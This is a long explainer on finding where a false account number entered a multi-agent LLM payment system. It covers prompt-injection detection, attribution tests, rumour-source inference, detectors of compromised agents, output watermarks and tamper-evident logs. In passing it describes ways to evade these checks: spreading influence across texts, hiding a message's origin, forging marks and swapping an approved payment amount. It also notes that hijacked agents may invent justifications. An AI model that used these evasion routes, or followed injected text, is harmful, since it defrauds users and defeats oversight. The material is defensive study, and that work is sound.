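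*CausalArmor* (Kim, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) uses this score to detect prompt injection. When an agent is about to do something risky, the method compares the influence of the user's request with that of each untrusted text. If a text has more influence than the request, it is treated as suspicious and a model removes any instructions from it. In tests with an attacker that adapted to the conversation, this cut the attack success rate against Gemini 3 Pro from 88.9 to 3.7 per cent. That figure measures how well the method blocks attacks, and the team didn't report how often it identified the right text.

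Small differences between two runs can build up and look like influence. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the agent's past actions fixed and repeating only the next step. It also ignores differences in wording that don't matter to the task. It rewrites commands in untrusted text as statements and keeps the facts, rather than deleting the text.

For example, "Please pay open invoices to the account ending 7715" might become "The text states that open invoices should be paid to the account ending 7715". The Payer would probably still pay 7715, so AttriGuard would allow the payment. He and colleagues exclude cases where the user lets outside text fully determine a critical detail, and paying whatever account a supplier's page lists comes close to that. Their test can detect instructions on a page but wouldn't detect a false account number.

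#### What to put in place of the source

Deleting the page would stop the payment in all three histories, because the agents would have no invoice to work from. Testing by deletion would therefore make even an accurate page look responsible. A better test is to replace the account number with an invented one, such as 5555, and see whether the invented number reaches the Payer. The table shows the results with real payments switched off.

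| Change | Fraudster's page | Dishonest employee | Honest mix-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the page's text | No payment | No payment | No payment |
| Put 5555 on the page | Pays 5555 | Pays 7715 | Pays 7715 if the mix-up recurs |
| Put 5555 in the summary | Pays 5555 | Pays 5555 | Pays 7715 if the mix-up recurs |

The second row separates the fraudster's page from the other two histories, and the third separates the employee from the mix-up. Testing the mix-up would again take several runs.

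#### Random outputs

A model may act differently from one run to the next even when nothing changes. Suppose the Payer skips its phone call in 12 of 20 runs with the surcharge warning and in 8 of 20 without it. If the warning had no effect, a gap at least that large would appear by chance about three times in ten, so the investigator would need more runs.

The investigator would learn even less from a single rerun, because at those rates the Payer would make the call 60 per cent of the time without the warning and 40 per cent of the time with it.

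#### Two sources that each suffice, or that act only together

Now suppose the number 7715 appears both on the page and in the memory note. The investigator runs the payment 20 times with each combination of the two texts and counts the payments to 7715. The columns show three possible sets of results, without the random variation that real counts would have.

| Texts in the input | Only the page matters | Either text is enough | Both are needed |
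|---|---|---|---|
| Page and note | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Note only | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Page only | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If either text is enough on its own, removing one at a time changes nothing, and both look harmless. *One Fact, Many Places* (2026) describes the same problem in questions about long documents, where an answer can survive when one copy of a fact is hidden. Similarly, in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), removing an agent has no effect if an identical agent can do its work. A model may also already know a fact from its training, though this is unlikely with a fraudster's account number. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) tries to separate such prior knowledge from reliance on the input.

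If the payments require both texts, removing either one prevents all 16, so adding the two effects gives 32, twice the true total. NeuroTaint removes sources one at a time and normally reports the one with the highest score, although Cai and colleagues say it reports both when two sources jointly cause a decision. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can also spread the influence over several texts so that each has only a weak effect.

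The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, averages a text's effect over every order in which the texts could be added. With two texts, the page's share is

$$\phi_{\text{page}}=\tfrac12\bigl[(v_{\text{page}}-v_{\text{neither}})+(v_{\text{both}}-v_{\text{note}})\bigr]$$

where each $v$ is a count from the table. If only the page matters, it gets all 16 of the extra payments. In the other two columns, the page and the note get 8 each. The shares add up correctly, but they hide a difference that matters for the repair. If both texts were needed, removing either would have prevented the payment, but if either was enough, the manufacturer would have had to remove both. The investigator should therefore report all four counts.

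Under Shapley values, a fraudster also benefits from repeating a claim. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (2025) explains that documents carrying the same information each receive a low value. If the false number appeared on ten pages and any one was enough, each would get only 1.6 of the 16 extra payments. Testing every combination of ten pages 20 times would take 20,480 runs. Finding all the copies of 7715 and removing them together would take far fewer.

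### Evidence that supports a claim and input that influenced it

A text can influence a payment without giving a good reason for it. Wang and colleagues say a text supports a claim if someone who reads only the text and the claim, and takes the text at face value, would find the claim sufficiently justified. A text can therefore support a claim even if the text is false or no agent ever read it.

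| Text | Led the agents to pay 7715? | Supports "Norvik's account ends in 7715"? |
|---|---|---|
| The fraudster's page | Yes | Yes, at face value |
| Another supplier's file, in the honest mix-up | Yes | No, it gives that supplier's account |
| A second fraudulent page that no agent opened | No | Yes, at face value |
| A supplier register with 0932, which the Payer read but ignored | No | No, it contradicts the claim |

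Tests that compare meaning can mistake similarity for influence. The second fraudulent page resembles the payment as closely as the first, and only the log shows that no agent opened it. NeuroTaint's false alarms on shared topics are a similar mistake. A removal test can mislead by flagging influence that needs no correction. It would correctly show that the other supplier's file influenced the Analyst, but that file was accurate.

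The Analyst's explanation can't settle the matter either. If the Analyst wrote that it took the number from Norvik's page, Wang and colleagues would record this as a declared link, the weakest kind, because a model can cite a passage it didn't use. A hijacked agent may also invent a reason for what it did, according to He and colleagues. The investigator can check the explanation by changing the number on the page and seeing whether the Analyst's recommendation changes.

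## Inferring the origin when no usable log survives

An investigator can change a page and rerun the payment only if someone kept the inputs. Suppose the manufacturer's harness saved no log of the Norvik payment, and the other company has already deleted the Analyst's log. The investigator might still learn which agents have 7715 in their saved notes, recover a few of their messages, or obtain a final report that several agents helped write.

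### Working back from who has the false claim

Epidemiologists face a similar problem when they look for the first person infected in an outbreak. Shah and Zaman (2009), in *Rumors in a Network*, worked out how to find the source of a rumour. They assume that the rumour starts with one member of a network, that anyone who hears it keeps it, and that it crosses each link after a random delay whose average is the same for every link. The investigator later sees who has the rumour and who is linked to whom, but not when anyone heard it.

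Their method counts the orders in which the rumour could have spread. If it started with agent $v$, every other agent must have heard it after the agents on the path back to $v$. In a network without loops, the number of possible orders is

$$R(v)=\frac{n!}{\prod_u T_u^v}$$

where $n$ is the number of infected agents and $T_u^v$ is the size of the branch that begins at agent $u$ and leads away from $v$, counting $u$ itself. For $v$, the branch is the whole infected group. If every agent in the network also has the same number of links, all these orders are equally likely, so the agent with the highest $R(v)$ is the best guess.

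Suppose five neighbouring agents, A to E, are infected in a much longer line.

| Suspected source | Branch sizes for A, B, C, D, E | $R(v)$ | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 120/120 = 1 | 1/16 |
| B | 1, 5, 3, 2, 1 | 120/30 = 4 | 4/16 |
| C | 1, 2, 5, 2, 1 | 120/20 = 6 | 6/16 |
| D | 1, 2, 3, 5, 1 | 120/30 = 4 | 4/16 |
| E | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 120/120 = 1 | 1/16 |

A rumour that starts with A can reach the other agents in only one order, while one that starts with C can spread left or right, so it can reach them in six. The middle agent is therefore the best guess, but it has only a 37.5 per cent chance of being the origin.

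When agents are connected in a line, Shah and Zaman prove that the chance of correctly guessing the source falls towards zero as the rumour spreads. With 101 infected agents, the middle one has only about an 8 per cent chance of being the source. The odds are better in branching networks. In an endless network without loops where every agent has three links, the chance of a correct guess settles at exactly one in four. With more links per agent, it also stays above zero but never exceeds one half in the long run. The chance approaches certainty only in some networks whose branches grow more slowly and at similar rates.

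In simulations on less regular networks, including the US power grid and part of the internet, the method found either the source or a point within a few steps of it. That could narrow a search among thousands of computers, but it may not help in the payment chain, where every agent is within three steps of every other.

#### Busy agents look guilty

The formula can also mislead when some agents have many more links than others. Suppose a false claim has reached an orchestrator and three of the five workers linked to it. $R(v)$ is 6 for the orchestrator and 2 for each infected worker, which would give the orchestrator a 50 per cent chance of being the source.

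But the orders are no longer equally likely. A claim that starts with the orchestrator could reach any of ten sets of three workers, so the observed set has probability 1/10. A claim that starts with one of the infected workers must go to the orchestrator first and then reach two of the other four workers. There are six such pairs, so the probability is 1/6. If all four infected agents were equally suspect beforehand, the orchestrator's chance of being the origin is 1/6 and each infected worker's is 5/18, or about 28 per cent. Shah and Zaman propose a correction for uneven links that gives the right answer here. Without it, an investigator would suspect the orchestrator mainly because it is linked to every worker.

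### Where agent systems break the assumptions

Links between agents often run in one direction. If all four payment agents have the number 7715, the formula gives weights of 1, 3, 3 and 1, so it ranks the Summariser and the Analyst above the Reader. But messages in this chain move only towards the Payer, so only the Reader could have passed the number to all the others.

One-way links make this case easier, because the first agent in the chain that has 7715 is where the number appeared. That is the Reader if the fraudster planted the page, the Summariser if the employee swapped the number, and the Analyst in the honest mix-up. This is good evidence only if the investigator can trust the saved notes. The employee could have edited the Reader's notes, and an agent that saves nothing would appear never to have had the number. Shared memory also creates links that don't appear on any diagram.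 If the Analyst saved its mistaken number there and the Reader later picked it up, the Reader would wrongly look like the origin.

Even a list of contact times can rule out some possible origins. If A met B before B met C, an infection could travel through B from A to C, but not from C to A. Brack, Sterchi and colleagues (2026) compared seven methods for finding the source on eight networks with known contact times in *Finding Patient Zero in Temporal Contact Networks*. For agents, a model provider's bill might still show these times after the messages are gone.

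Most of the methods give each candidate a probability instead of naming one, because the same outcome could usually have come from several sources. If two people met and both are now infected, that doesn't show who was infected first. Three of the seven methods calculate as if each person's infection were independent of the others', and Brack and colleagues found that all three gave overconfident probabilities. Another method compares the real outbreak with simulated ones. It did well when some people's infection status was unknown, as the Analyst's might be, but was mediocre otherwise.

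Agents also differ in how readily they pass on a claim. On two of the frameworks that Xie and colleagues tested, errors spread much further from the coordinator than from a worker. If every agent on such a framework has the false claim, the coordinator is much more likely to be the origin than a calculation with equal rates would show. The correction goes the other way in the orchestrator example, so an investigator who doesn't know the rates can't tell which way to adjust the guess.

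Newer methods still depend on assumptions about how the infection spreads. In *Graph Neural Networks for Source Detection*, Sterchi, Brack and Hilfiker (2025) tested neural networks trained on thousands of simulated outbreaks with known sources, and these networks clearly beat the older methods tested. Several earlier papers had described such networks as independent of how the infection spreads. Sterchi and colleagues call that description misleading because somebody has to choose the simulation's rules. *Finding Patient Zero via Low-Dimensional Geometric Embeddings* (2026) also assumes a known network, a single source and one infection probability for every link. An operator could estimate infection rates by planting harmless false claims in a copy of its system, but the rates might differ for a new model or a differently worded claim.

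There may also be more than one source. If three agents fetch the fraudster's page separately, none of them infected the others, but a method designed to find one source will still pick one of them. Three of the neural methods that Sterchi and colleagues reviewed can look for several sources, but at least two of them must be given the number of sources in advance.

#### Spreading a message to hide its source

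Someone who controls how a message travels can make the pattern of spread misleading. *Hiding the Rumor Source* (Fanti, Kairouz and colleagues, 2015) introduces a way to do this to protect people who post anonymously. The source first passes the message to one randomly chosen neighbour, which becomes a false centre and passes it to its other neighbours. From then on, the false centre either keeps its role or hands it to a neighbour farther from the source. The message spreads at a controlled pace, so the group that has received it regularly becomes symmetrical around the current false centre.

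Suppose everyone has three links. After the first two steps, four members have the message: the false centre and its three neighbours. The centre can't be the source, and each neighbour has a one-in-three chance of being it, but Shah and Zaman's formula would give the centre a 50 per cent chance and each neighbour about 17 per cent. In an infinite regular network, this method makes everyone who has the message almost equally likely to have started it, and the message takes at most twice as long to spread as it would by the fastest possible route. Fanti and colleagues found that the method also hid the source well in simulations on part of the Facebook network.

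The protection weakens if the same source acts repeatedly. Rácz and Richey (2020) studied an investigator with several independent snapshots in *Rumor source detection with multiple observations under adaptive diffusions*. The source can still hide to some extent from an investigator with two snapshots, but with three, a simple algorithm finds it with a probability that doesn't shrink as the message spreads, whichever version of the hiding method the source used.

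Both results assume that every member follows the spreading rules exactly. An injected prompt could tell each agent when to forward it and to whom, but agents may ignore or garble such instructions. An attacker also has easier options, such as planting the text with an agent that communicates with all the others.

### Looking for suspicious behaviour

Another approach is to look for agents whose messages are unusual. This can help only if some of the messages survive, or if someone kept the scores from a detector that was running at the time.

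Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *G-Safeguard*, introduced a detector that checks the agents after each round of conversation:

1. A text model turns each agent's messages into a list of numbers and does the same for the messages sent over each link.
2. A neural network adjusts each agent's numbers using those of its neighbours and links.
3. A classifier turns the result into a probability that the agent is under attack.
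4. G-Safeguard cuts the outgoing links of high-risk agents.

The team trained G-Safeguard on conversations in which some agents had orders to mislead the others. In one test, GPT-4o-mini agents arranged in a chain answered common-sense questions. Without protection, the share of agents giving wrong or malicious answers rose from 29 to 46 per cent over three rounds. With G-Safeguard, it ended at 27.5 per cent. But with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the detector made attacks through tools more successful in all four network shapes the team tried.

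Wang and colleagues also report that G-Safeguard recognised attackers with more than 80 per cent accuracy in teams with assigned roles. The chance that a flag is correct depends on how common attackers are. Suppose a detector flags 80 per cent of hostile agents and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the rest. If exactly one of the four payment agents is hostile, a flagged agent is the hostile one 57 per cent of the time. If only one payment run in a hundred involves a hostile agent, about 1 per cent of flags are correct. A flag is therefore much stronger evidence after a confirmed insider attack than during routine monitoring.

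#### Later detectors

G-Safeguard needs labelled examples of attacks, which an operator may not have. *BlindGuard* (2025) and XG-Guard, the method in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), don't need them; they look for agents that deviate from the normal pattern. *SAIGuard* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks messages instead of agents. It uses a neural network to estimate how an incoming message would change the state of each agent and of the whole group. If the estimate is too far from what the network learned from normal runs, the system removes the message or has the sender rewrite it.

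Shi and colleagues compared the methods in systems of eight GPT-4o-mini agents facing three attacks at a time. The figures are averages over four kinds of attack and four network shapes.

| Method | Needs labelled attacks? | What it acts on | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | n/a | n/a | 34.6% |
| G-Safeguard | Yes | The suspected agent | 17.4% |
| BlindGuard | No | The suspected agent | 20.3% |
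| XG-Guard | No | The suspected agent | 16.5% |
| SAIGuard | No | The suspected message | 5.4% |

These rates measure how well each method limits the damage, not how often it finds the origin. A detector could stop an attack by cutting off a carrier without identifying the agent that took in the hostile text. SAIGuard comes closest to locating the entry point, because when it flags a message from outside the system, it identifies both the message and the agent about to receive it. In tests with poisoned memory, over 98 per cent of the messages it flagged were harmful, and it caught 99 per cent of the harmful ones.

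An attack can be hard to trace to one agent even when its effect on the whole system is obvious. Shi and colleagues attacked one of six agents through a tool and compared the run with a normal one. No agent's state differed from normal by more than 3 per cent, but the combined state of the group differed by 52 per cent.

#### Telling the source from the agents it infected

G-Safeguard, BlindGuard and XG-Guard label each agent as suspicious or not. In G-Safeguard's formal description, the set of attacked agents grows each round as more agents pick up the false content, so an agent flagged in round three could be the first attacker or its latest victim. If the system saved the round in which each agent was first flagged, that record would be a useful clue to the origin.

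*INFA-Guard* gives each agent two scores, one for being an attacker and one for being infected, meaning persuaded by an attacker. It replaces attackers but only corrects infected agents. With GPT-4o-mini agents, 2.1 per cent misbehaved after three rounds of tool attacks, compared with 13.1 per cent under G-Safeguard. But the paper doesn't report how often it classifies agents correctly. It could achieve the same result while confusing some attackers with their victims, since replacing or correcting either would stop the harm.

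INFA-Guard defines an infected agent as one that wasn't attacked directly and that resisted the attack at first but later gave in. This definition makes sense in a debate with several rounds, but in the payment chain each agent writes only once, so there is no earlier answer to compare with.

INFA-Guard also assumes that an infection came from a neighbour. If one agent looks increasingly infected and none of its neighbours do, the method adds the most suspicious neighbour to its list. It could therefore list the wrong agent when the false claim came from a web page or an old file. In the honest mix-up, the Analyst's number came from another supplier's file, but INFA-Guard could list the Summariser.

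The sender is also not at fault when someone alters its message in transit. A detector that judges agents by what others receive from them would then isolate the wrong agent. SAIGuard discards the message and requests a new one from the sender. This works if the Summariser wrote 0932 and someone changed it to 7715 in transit, but a malicious Summariser would send 7715 again.

The agents' behaviour is probably least useful for finding the origin if the fraudster wrote the page. In that case, the Reader copied the page as it copies every page, and the Summariser and the Analyst did their usual work. Their messages looked normal apart from four digits, which a detector that compares tone, topic and wording is unlikely to flag.

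### Marks and style in the final text

Sometimes only the finished text remains, for example after someone has pasted it into an email. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose putting evidence of authorship into the words themselves. Their method, Implicit Execution Tracing, gives each agent a secret key. A language model scores every token it could write next, and the method slightly raises or lowers these scores in a pattern that depends on the key and the preceding text. The agent still writes ordinary sentences, but over a long passage it chooses the tokens its key favours slightly more often than it would by chance.

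An auditor with a list of all the keys can later look for these patterns. For each agent $a$, the auditor calculates

$$f(t,a)=\frac{1}{w}\sum_{j=t}^{t+w-1}x_j(a)$$

where $x_j(a)$ measures how strongly agent $a$'s key favoured the token at position $j$, and $w$ is the length of the passage, normally 64 tokens. The auditor slides this window along the text, looks for places where the leading agent's advantage changes, and divides the text there. Each section then goes to the agent with the highest score.

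Longer text makes a mark easier to detect, as a simpler scheme shows. Suppose a key favours half of all words at each step, and its agent picks a favoured word 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. A 64-word text would then contain about 38 favoured words instead of 32, a count that unmarked text would match or exceed about 8 per cent of the time. A 640-word text would contain about 384 instead of 320, which would almost never happen by chance. The Analyst's recommendation to pay Norvik was nine words long, counting the numbers. The most important word, 7715, probably carried almost no mark, because a model copying an account number has no real choice of digits.

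#### How well the marks worked

Nian and colleagues tested the method on text from teams of four, five or six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 samples for each of the nine combinations. All the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small 2024 model. The auditor matched between 81.8 and 86.7 per cent of tokens to the right agent. For a chain of four, adding the keys of eight agents that had not taken part barely changed the result. The marks did not noticeably lower scores on arithmetic and school mathematics, but each set had only 100 problems, too few to rule out a small loss.

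| Method | Does it need marks? | Tokens matched to the right agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini or DeepSeek-V3.1 reading the text | No | 19–32% |
| Statistical comparison with a profile of each agent | No | 73–77% |
| Two earlier marking schemes, with a key for each agent | Yes | 74–84% |
| Implicit Execution Tracing | Yes | 82–87% |

The second row matters most for an investigator whose agents never used marks. This method compares the text with a profile of each agent and assumes that the author doesn't change often. It came within 5 to 12 percentage points of Implicit Execution Tracing, so content and style alone can identify authors fairly well when an investigator has a usable profile of each agent. The two language models did far worse, but they had no profiles and had to work out from the text alone which passages shared an author. All the agents used the same underlying model, which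 probably made their styles harder to tell apart. None of these tests included an agent deliberately imitating another.

#### From authorship to fault

Knowing which agent wrote a passage doesn't show which agent caused the failure. Nian and colleagues tested whether a language model could identify the agent at fault on Who&When, the benchmark of failed runs, after they had removed the agents' names and used the marks to restore them. The model was right in 21.5 to 24.5 per cent of cases, depending on how it read the log, compared with 0 to 4.2 per cent without the marks.

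The low figures without marks are to be expected, because a model can't name the right agent when every agent in the log has the same name. A fairer comparison is with picking at random from a list of the agents. The test mainly used Who&When's automatically generated systems, where a random guess finds the agent at fault 29.1 per cent of the time. The model therefore did worse than guessing even with the restored names. This is partly because the judge was also Llama 3.1 8B, which found the right agent only 33 to 54 per cent of the time with the original names. A stronger judge might do better with the same marks.

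#### What the marks can't show

The method needs cooperation before anything goes wrong. Each agent must apply its key as it writes. This requires access to the model's token scores, which an outside model provider may not offer. The other company would have to mark the Analyst's output and register its key with an auditor the manufacturer also trusts. A dishonest employee could also switch off the Summariser's marks.

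Ordinary editing weakens the marks only a little. In a test on a chain of four agents, translating the text into French and back reduced token accuracy by about 2 per cent. Translating it into Chinese and back reduced accuracy by about 5 per cent, and replacing a tenth of the sections with unmarked text had a similar effect. The auditor already knew where each agent's text began and ended, and nobody was trying to remove the marks. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that heavier rewriting gradually erases them.

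The method also has no defence against forgery, which is outside its stated scope. Anyone with the Reader's key could write as the Reader, and a forger may not even need the key. Because the marks survive small edits, a dishonest Summariser could take a long passage by the Reader, change 0932 to 7715 and pass it on, and the auditor would still attribute it to the Reader. A mark can therefore support a claim about who wrote most of a passage but can't show that nobody altered it, whereas a digital signature would fail after the same change.

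The method can also misattribute text that comes from outside the system. As described, it always attributes a section to the registered agent with the highest score and has no category for an unknown author. If the final report quoted the fraudster's page word for word, the auditor could attribute the quotation to one of the manufacturer's own agents.

Even a correct match may identify only an agent that passed the claim on. When the Summariser rewords the fraudster's claim, the new sentence carries the Summariser's mark. The more thoroughly each agent rewrites what it receives, the more the marks point to the last agent that rewrote the text.

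### When to investigate, isolate or accuse

The pattern of spread is enough to decide which agent to examine first, because looking at the wrong agent's notes does little harm. In a line of five agents, the middle one is the best place to start even though it is probably not the source. The ranking should account for one-way links and for how many other agents each one talks to. A flag from a detector or an unmarked passage in an odd style would also justify a closer look.

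Temporary isolation needs a stronger reason, but not proof that the agent was responsible. Suppose Norvik sends another invoice for €18,400, and holding the payment while someone phones the supplier costs €50. If the call would reliably catch a false account number, it is worth making whenever the chance of one is above about 0.3 per cent. A detector's flag could easily justify the call. Shutting down the flagged agent costs more, and Shi and colleagues warn that it can disrupt the whole team if the agent has a central role. The manufacturer could instead hold only payments to new account numbers, which would limit the damage whichever agent was responsible. A long passage that carries the Summariser's mark and contains a false claim would be a good reason to pause the Summariser, since even if it only passed the claim on, it may have saved the claim and could repeat it.

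None of this evidence is strong enough by itself to accuse anyone. Combining it helps less than it might seem to, because G-Safeguard and similar detectors already use the links between agents. If a detector and the pattern of spread both point to the orchestrator, the reason may be only that it has many links. Before accusing the employee who runs the Summariser, the manufacturer would need evidence the employee couldn't have produced or changed, such as the model provider's copies of the Summariser's input showing 0932 and its output showing 7715. Even that would show only that the Summariser changed the number, so the manufacturer would still have to rule out a mistake by the model.

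## Building a record that several parties can check

The investigator wouldn't have to guess from saved notes or writing style if the agents had recorded the payment as it happened, in a form that neither company could later rewrite or deny. For the Norvik payment, this record could be small, with one entry for each message, memory access and tool result. The companies can store the full texts separately, as long as each entry contains a hash of its text.

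### What each entry needs

Each field answers a question that the other fields leave open.

| Field | What nobody could establish without it |
|---|---|
| Sender | Which agent passed on 7715 |
| Receiver | Whether a message was meant for the Analyst or copied from another exchange |
| Content hash | Whether the text a company produces now is the text an agent sent then |
| Parent messages | What the Analyst had received when it wrote its recommendation |
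| Memory reads and writes | Whether 7715 came from an earlier task, and which agent saved it |
| Tool results | Whether the page gave 7715 or the Reader introduced it |
| Model and prompt version | Whether somebody had changed the Summariser's model or instructions |
| Time and sequence number | Whether a correction reached the Payer before it sent the money |
| Sender's signature | Whether the Reader sent a message that it now denies sending |
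| Receiver's signature | Whether the Summariser received a message that it now denies receiving |

The harness should list everything in the agent's input as parents, not only what the agent says it relied on, so that the investigator can later test the influence of each text.

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a longer entry that also records safety checks and human approval. Those fields would show whether a person had approved the new account, but the investigator doesn't need them to find where 7715 entered. The recorder leaves out the model's reasoning, partly because some model providers may forbid customers from logging it.

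Separate fields also make a log easier to search. When Bindschaedler and colleagues simulated a prompt injection and searched the text of an ordinary log for safety checks, they got 79 matches, only one of them correct. A search by field returned only that match. They wrote both the incident and the queries, so a real investigation might benefit less.

### Tracing 7715 through six entries

Suppose the agents had kept the six entries below. The last three columns show the account number in each entry under the three possible histories.

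| Entry | Parents | Fraudster's page | Dishonest employee | Honest mix-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The Reader fetches the page | None | 7715 | 0932 | 0932 |
| 2. The Reader writes to the Summariser | 1 | 7715 | 0932 | 0932 |
| 3. The Summariser writes to the Analyst | 2 | 7715 | 7715 | 0932 |
| 4. The Analyst reads its supplier files | An earlier task | No 7715 | No 7715 | 7715, for another supplier |
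| 5. The Analyst writes to the Payer | 3, 4 | 7715 | 7715 | 7715 |
| 6. The bank confirms the payment | 5 | 7715 | 7715 | 7715 |

The investigator starts at entry 6 and works backwards, checking the signatures, comparing each saved text with its hash and looking up each entry's parents. If the fraudster planted the page, 7715 appears all the way back to entry 1, which has no parent. In that case, the page is the external source and the Reader is the entry agent.

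If the employee swapped the number, entry 3 contains 7715 but its only parent contains 0932, so the change happened inside the Summariser. The prompt version may show that someone altered the Summariser's instructions. If the prompt was the approved one, either the model made a mistake or the harness changed the text afterwards. The model provider's copy of the reply could show which.

In the honest mix-up, the Analyst received 0932 from the Summariser and read 7715 in another supplier's file. Without entry 4, the investigator would know that the Analyst introduced the wrong number but not that the number came from an accurate file.

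### Signed messages and receipts

When the Reader sends its message, its harness signs all the fields together. The Summariser's harness checks the signature, signs the same entry and sends it back as a receipt. Each side keeps a copy with both signatures, so neither can later deny the exchange.

The Summariser could still read the message and refuse to sign for it. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007), a system for finding misbehaving computers in a network, marks a silent computer as suspected rather than proven to have misbehaved, because the message may only be late. Other computers can then refuse to deal with it until it acknowledges the message. The manufacturer could similarly have the Payer act only if every message behind a recommendation has a receipt.

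A signature also has to cover the exact content. Arslan (2026) describes a fault in *Janus*, a system that approves and records agents' actions. An approval was tied to an attempt at a step but not to the proposal itself, so an agent could request approval for a payment of 100, change the amount to 1,000,000 while a person was deciding, and have the approval count for the larger payment. Checking each decision separately didn't reveal the fault. Arslan's first repair tied the approval to the proposal, but there were five ways around it.

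### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A hash chain protects the order of a log's entries, but it can't reveal changes to the last one. Bindschaedler and colleagues tampered with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The chain alone detected nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions. It missed the edit and the deletion of the final entry because no later entry held that entry's hash.

Checking one entry against a hash chain can also mean going through much of the log. A Merkle tree shortens the check by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains. If $h_1$ to $h_6$ are the hashes of the six entries, $H$ is the hash function and $\Vert$ joins two values, then

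$$h_{12}=H(h_1\Vert h_2),\qquad h_{34}=H(h_3\Vert h_4),\qquad h_{56}=H(h_5\Vert h_6)$$

$$R_4=H(h_{12}\Vert h_{34}),\qquad R_6=H(R_4\Vert h_{56})$$

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, its keeper hands over the entry and the hashes $h_4$, $h_{12}$ and $h_{56}$. The checker calculates $h_3$ from the entry, combines it with $h_4$ to get $h_{34}$, and continues up to the root. If the result equals $R_6$, the entry is in the log. The checker doesn't see any other entries, so the other company could prove what the Analyst received without revealing its other customers' records.

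The proof grows slowly, at about $\log_2 n$ hashes for $n$ entries. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026), which proposes such a log for agents on personal computers, reports a proof of 448 bytes for 10,000 entries, or 14 hashes of 32 bytes each.

The tree can also show that a log's keeper has added entries without changing earlier ones. Suppose an auditor saved $R_4$ after the fourth entry. The keeper later supplies $h_{56}$, and the auditor checks that it combines with $R_4$ to give $R_6$. If someone has changed any of the first four entries, the check fails.

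### Comparing roots and adding witnesses

Whoever controls the log could still keep two versions and show each company a different one. One version might record that the Analyst received 0932, and the other that it received 7715. Each version would be internally consistent, so neither company would notice anything wrong.

The companies can expose the deception by exchanging roots. If one key has signed two different roots for a six-entry log, the signatures prove that its holder kept two histories. If one log is longer, its keeper must prove that it grew from the shorter one. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, checks within a single log detected none of ten split histories, while comparison with roots stored elsewhere detected all ten.

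As with a hash chain, a fingerprint stored elsewhere also reveals when someone has edited old entries and recalculated the rest. Zhang acknowledges that *Right to History* has no defence of its own against someone who does this with full control of the computer.

The exchange works only if somebody makes the comparison. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) notes that Certificate Transparency, which keeps public logs of website certificates, called for such exchanges but left the method for later. NovaFabric, another recording system for agents, instead has outside witnesses sign each root before a checker accepts it. A witness should sign only if the new root extends the last one it signed.

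If $q$ of $n$ witnesses must sign, any two accepted roots share at least $2q-n$ witnesses. With three signatures required from four witnesses, a split history would succeed only if at least two witnesses each signed both conflicting roots. The manufacturer's bank and each company's accountant could be witnesses. They would see only roots, so they couldn't judge whether an entry was true. They would also need to sign before the Payer sends the money, because the log's controller can still rewrite anything that no outsider has recorded.

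### PeerReview and deterministic replay

A well-protected log records what each agent received and sent, but someone still has to judge whether the agent behaved correctly. PeerReview automates that judgment. Every computer logs its messages and its program's inputs and outputs. Any other computer can request that log, run the approved program on the recorded inputs and compare the results with the recorded outputs. If they differ, anyone can confirm the fault by repeating the run.

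Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a server with ten units of storage to lend. If it grants five units to one client and eight to another at the same time, each client sees a reasonable reply. The clients must combine their evidence to prove that the server broke its rules.

PeerReview guarantees that if a computer breaks the rules in a way that affects an honest one, the honest computers will eventually detect this and be able to prove which computer was responsible. An honest computer can always disprove a false accusation. The guarantee assumes that every computer can sign messages, that an honest one regularly checks each of the others, and that programs are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs.

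Replay can't check information from outside the system. A weather station could report a light breeze as a gale, and a Reader could likewise misreport a web page. Replay also tests only whether a program followed its rules, so a Reader that was told to copy pages would pass even if it copied the fraudster's page. Detection may also come too late. Haeberlen and colleagues say accountability isn't enough on its own when a fault does irreversible harm, such as a cash machine paying out money.

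### Replay with language models

A language model may reply differently to the same prompt, so an honest agent could fail a replay, and PeerReview would no longer protect it from false accusations. If the Analyst wrote 0932 in the replay, a checker that expected identical results would wrongly conclude that someone had tampered with the first reply.

Some models reproduce their outputs much more consistently than others. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) compared repeated outputs across nine models and seven providers, using a score where 1 means an exact match. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 scored 0.169.

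Zhou suggests accepting a replay if the score is at least 0.98 for code or 0.10 for prose. But models from different providers scored 0.114 on average when compared with one another, so the prose threshold could let a substituted model pass. Zhou therefore adds three other measures of similarity. All of these could miss a changed account number, since changing 7715 to 0932 in the Summariser's 70-character message leaves 94 per cent of the characters the same. The investigator should compare the account numbers directly.

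Random checks can limit how often a substituted model behaves differently. If it passes $n$ checks, then with confidence $1-\alpha$ it would fail on no more than a share

$$\varepsilon=1-\alpha^{1/n}$$

of similar prompts. For 50 checks and 99 per cent confidence, that is about 9 per cent, which leaves plenty of room for a targeted fraud. If one invoice in a thousand came from Norvik, a Summariser that changed only Norvik's number would have a 95 per cent chance of passing all 50 checks. Rerunning the disputed step would reveal more, provided the recorded input is genuine. Zhou's design has the sender sign each message so that a dishonest receiver can't invent an input to explain its output.

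The manufacturer could also avoid rerunning the model. Janus records the model's reply and lets an auditor recalculate the approval decisions that followed, using only the log. Ordinary software makes these decisions, so they are repeatable. To show that the model wrote the reply, the manufacturer would need a signature from someone outside the harness, such as the model provider.

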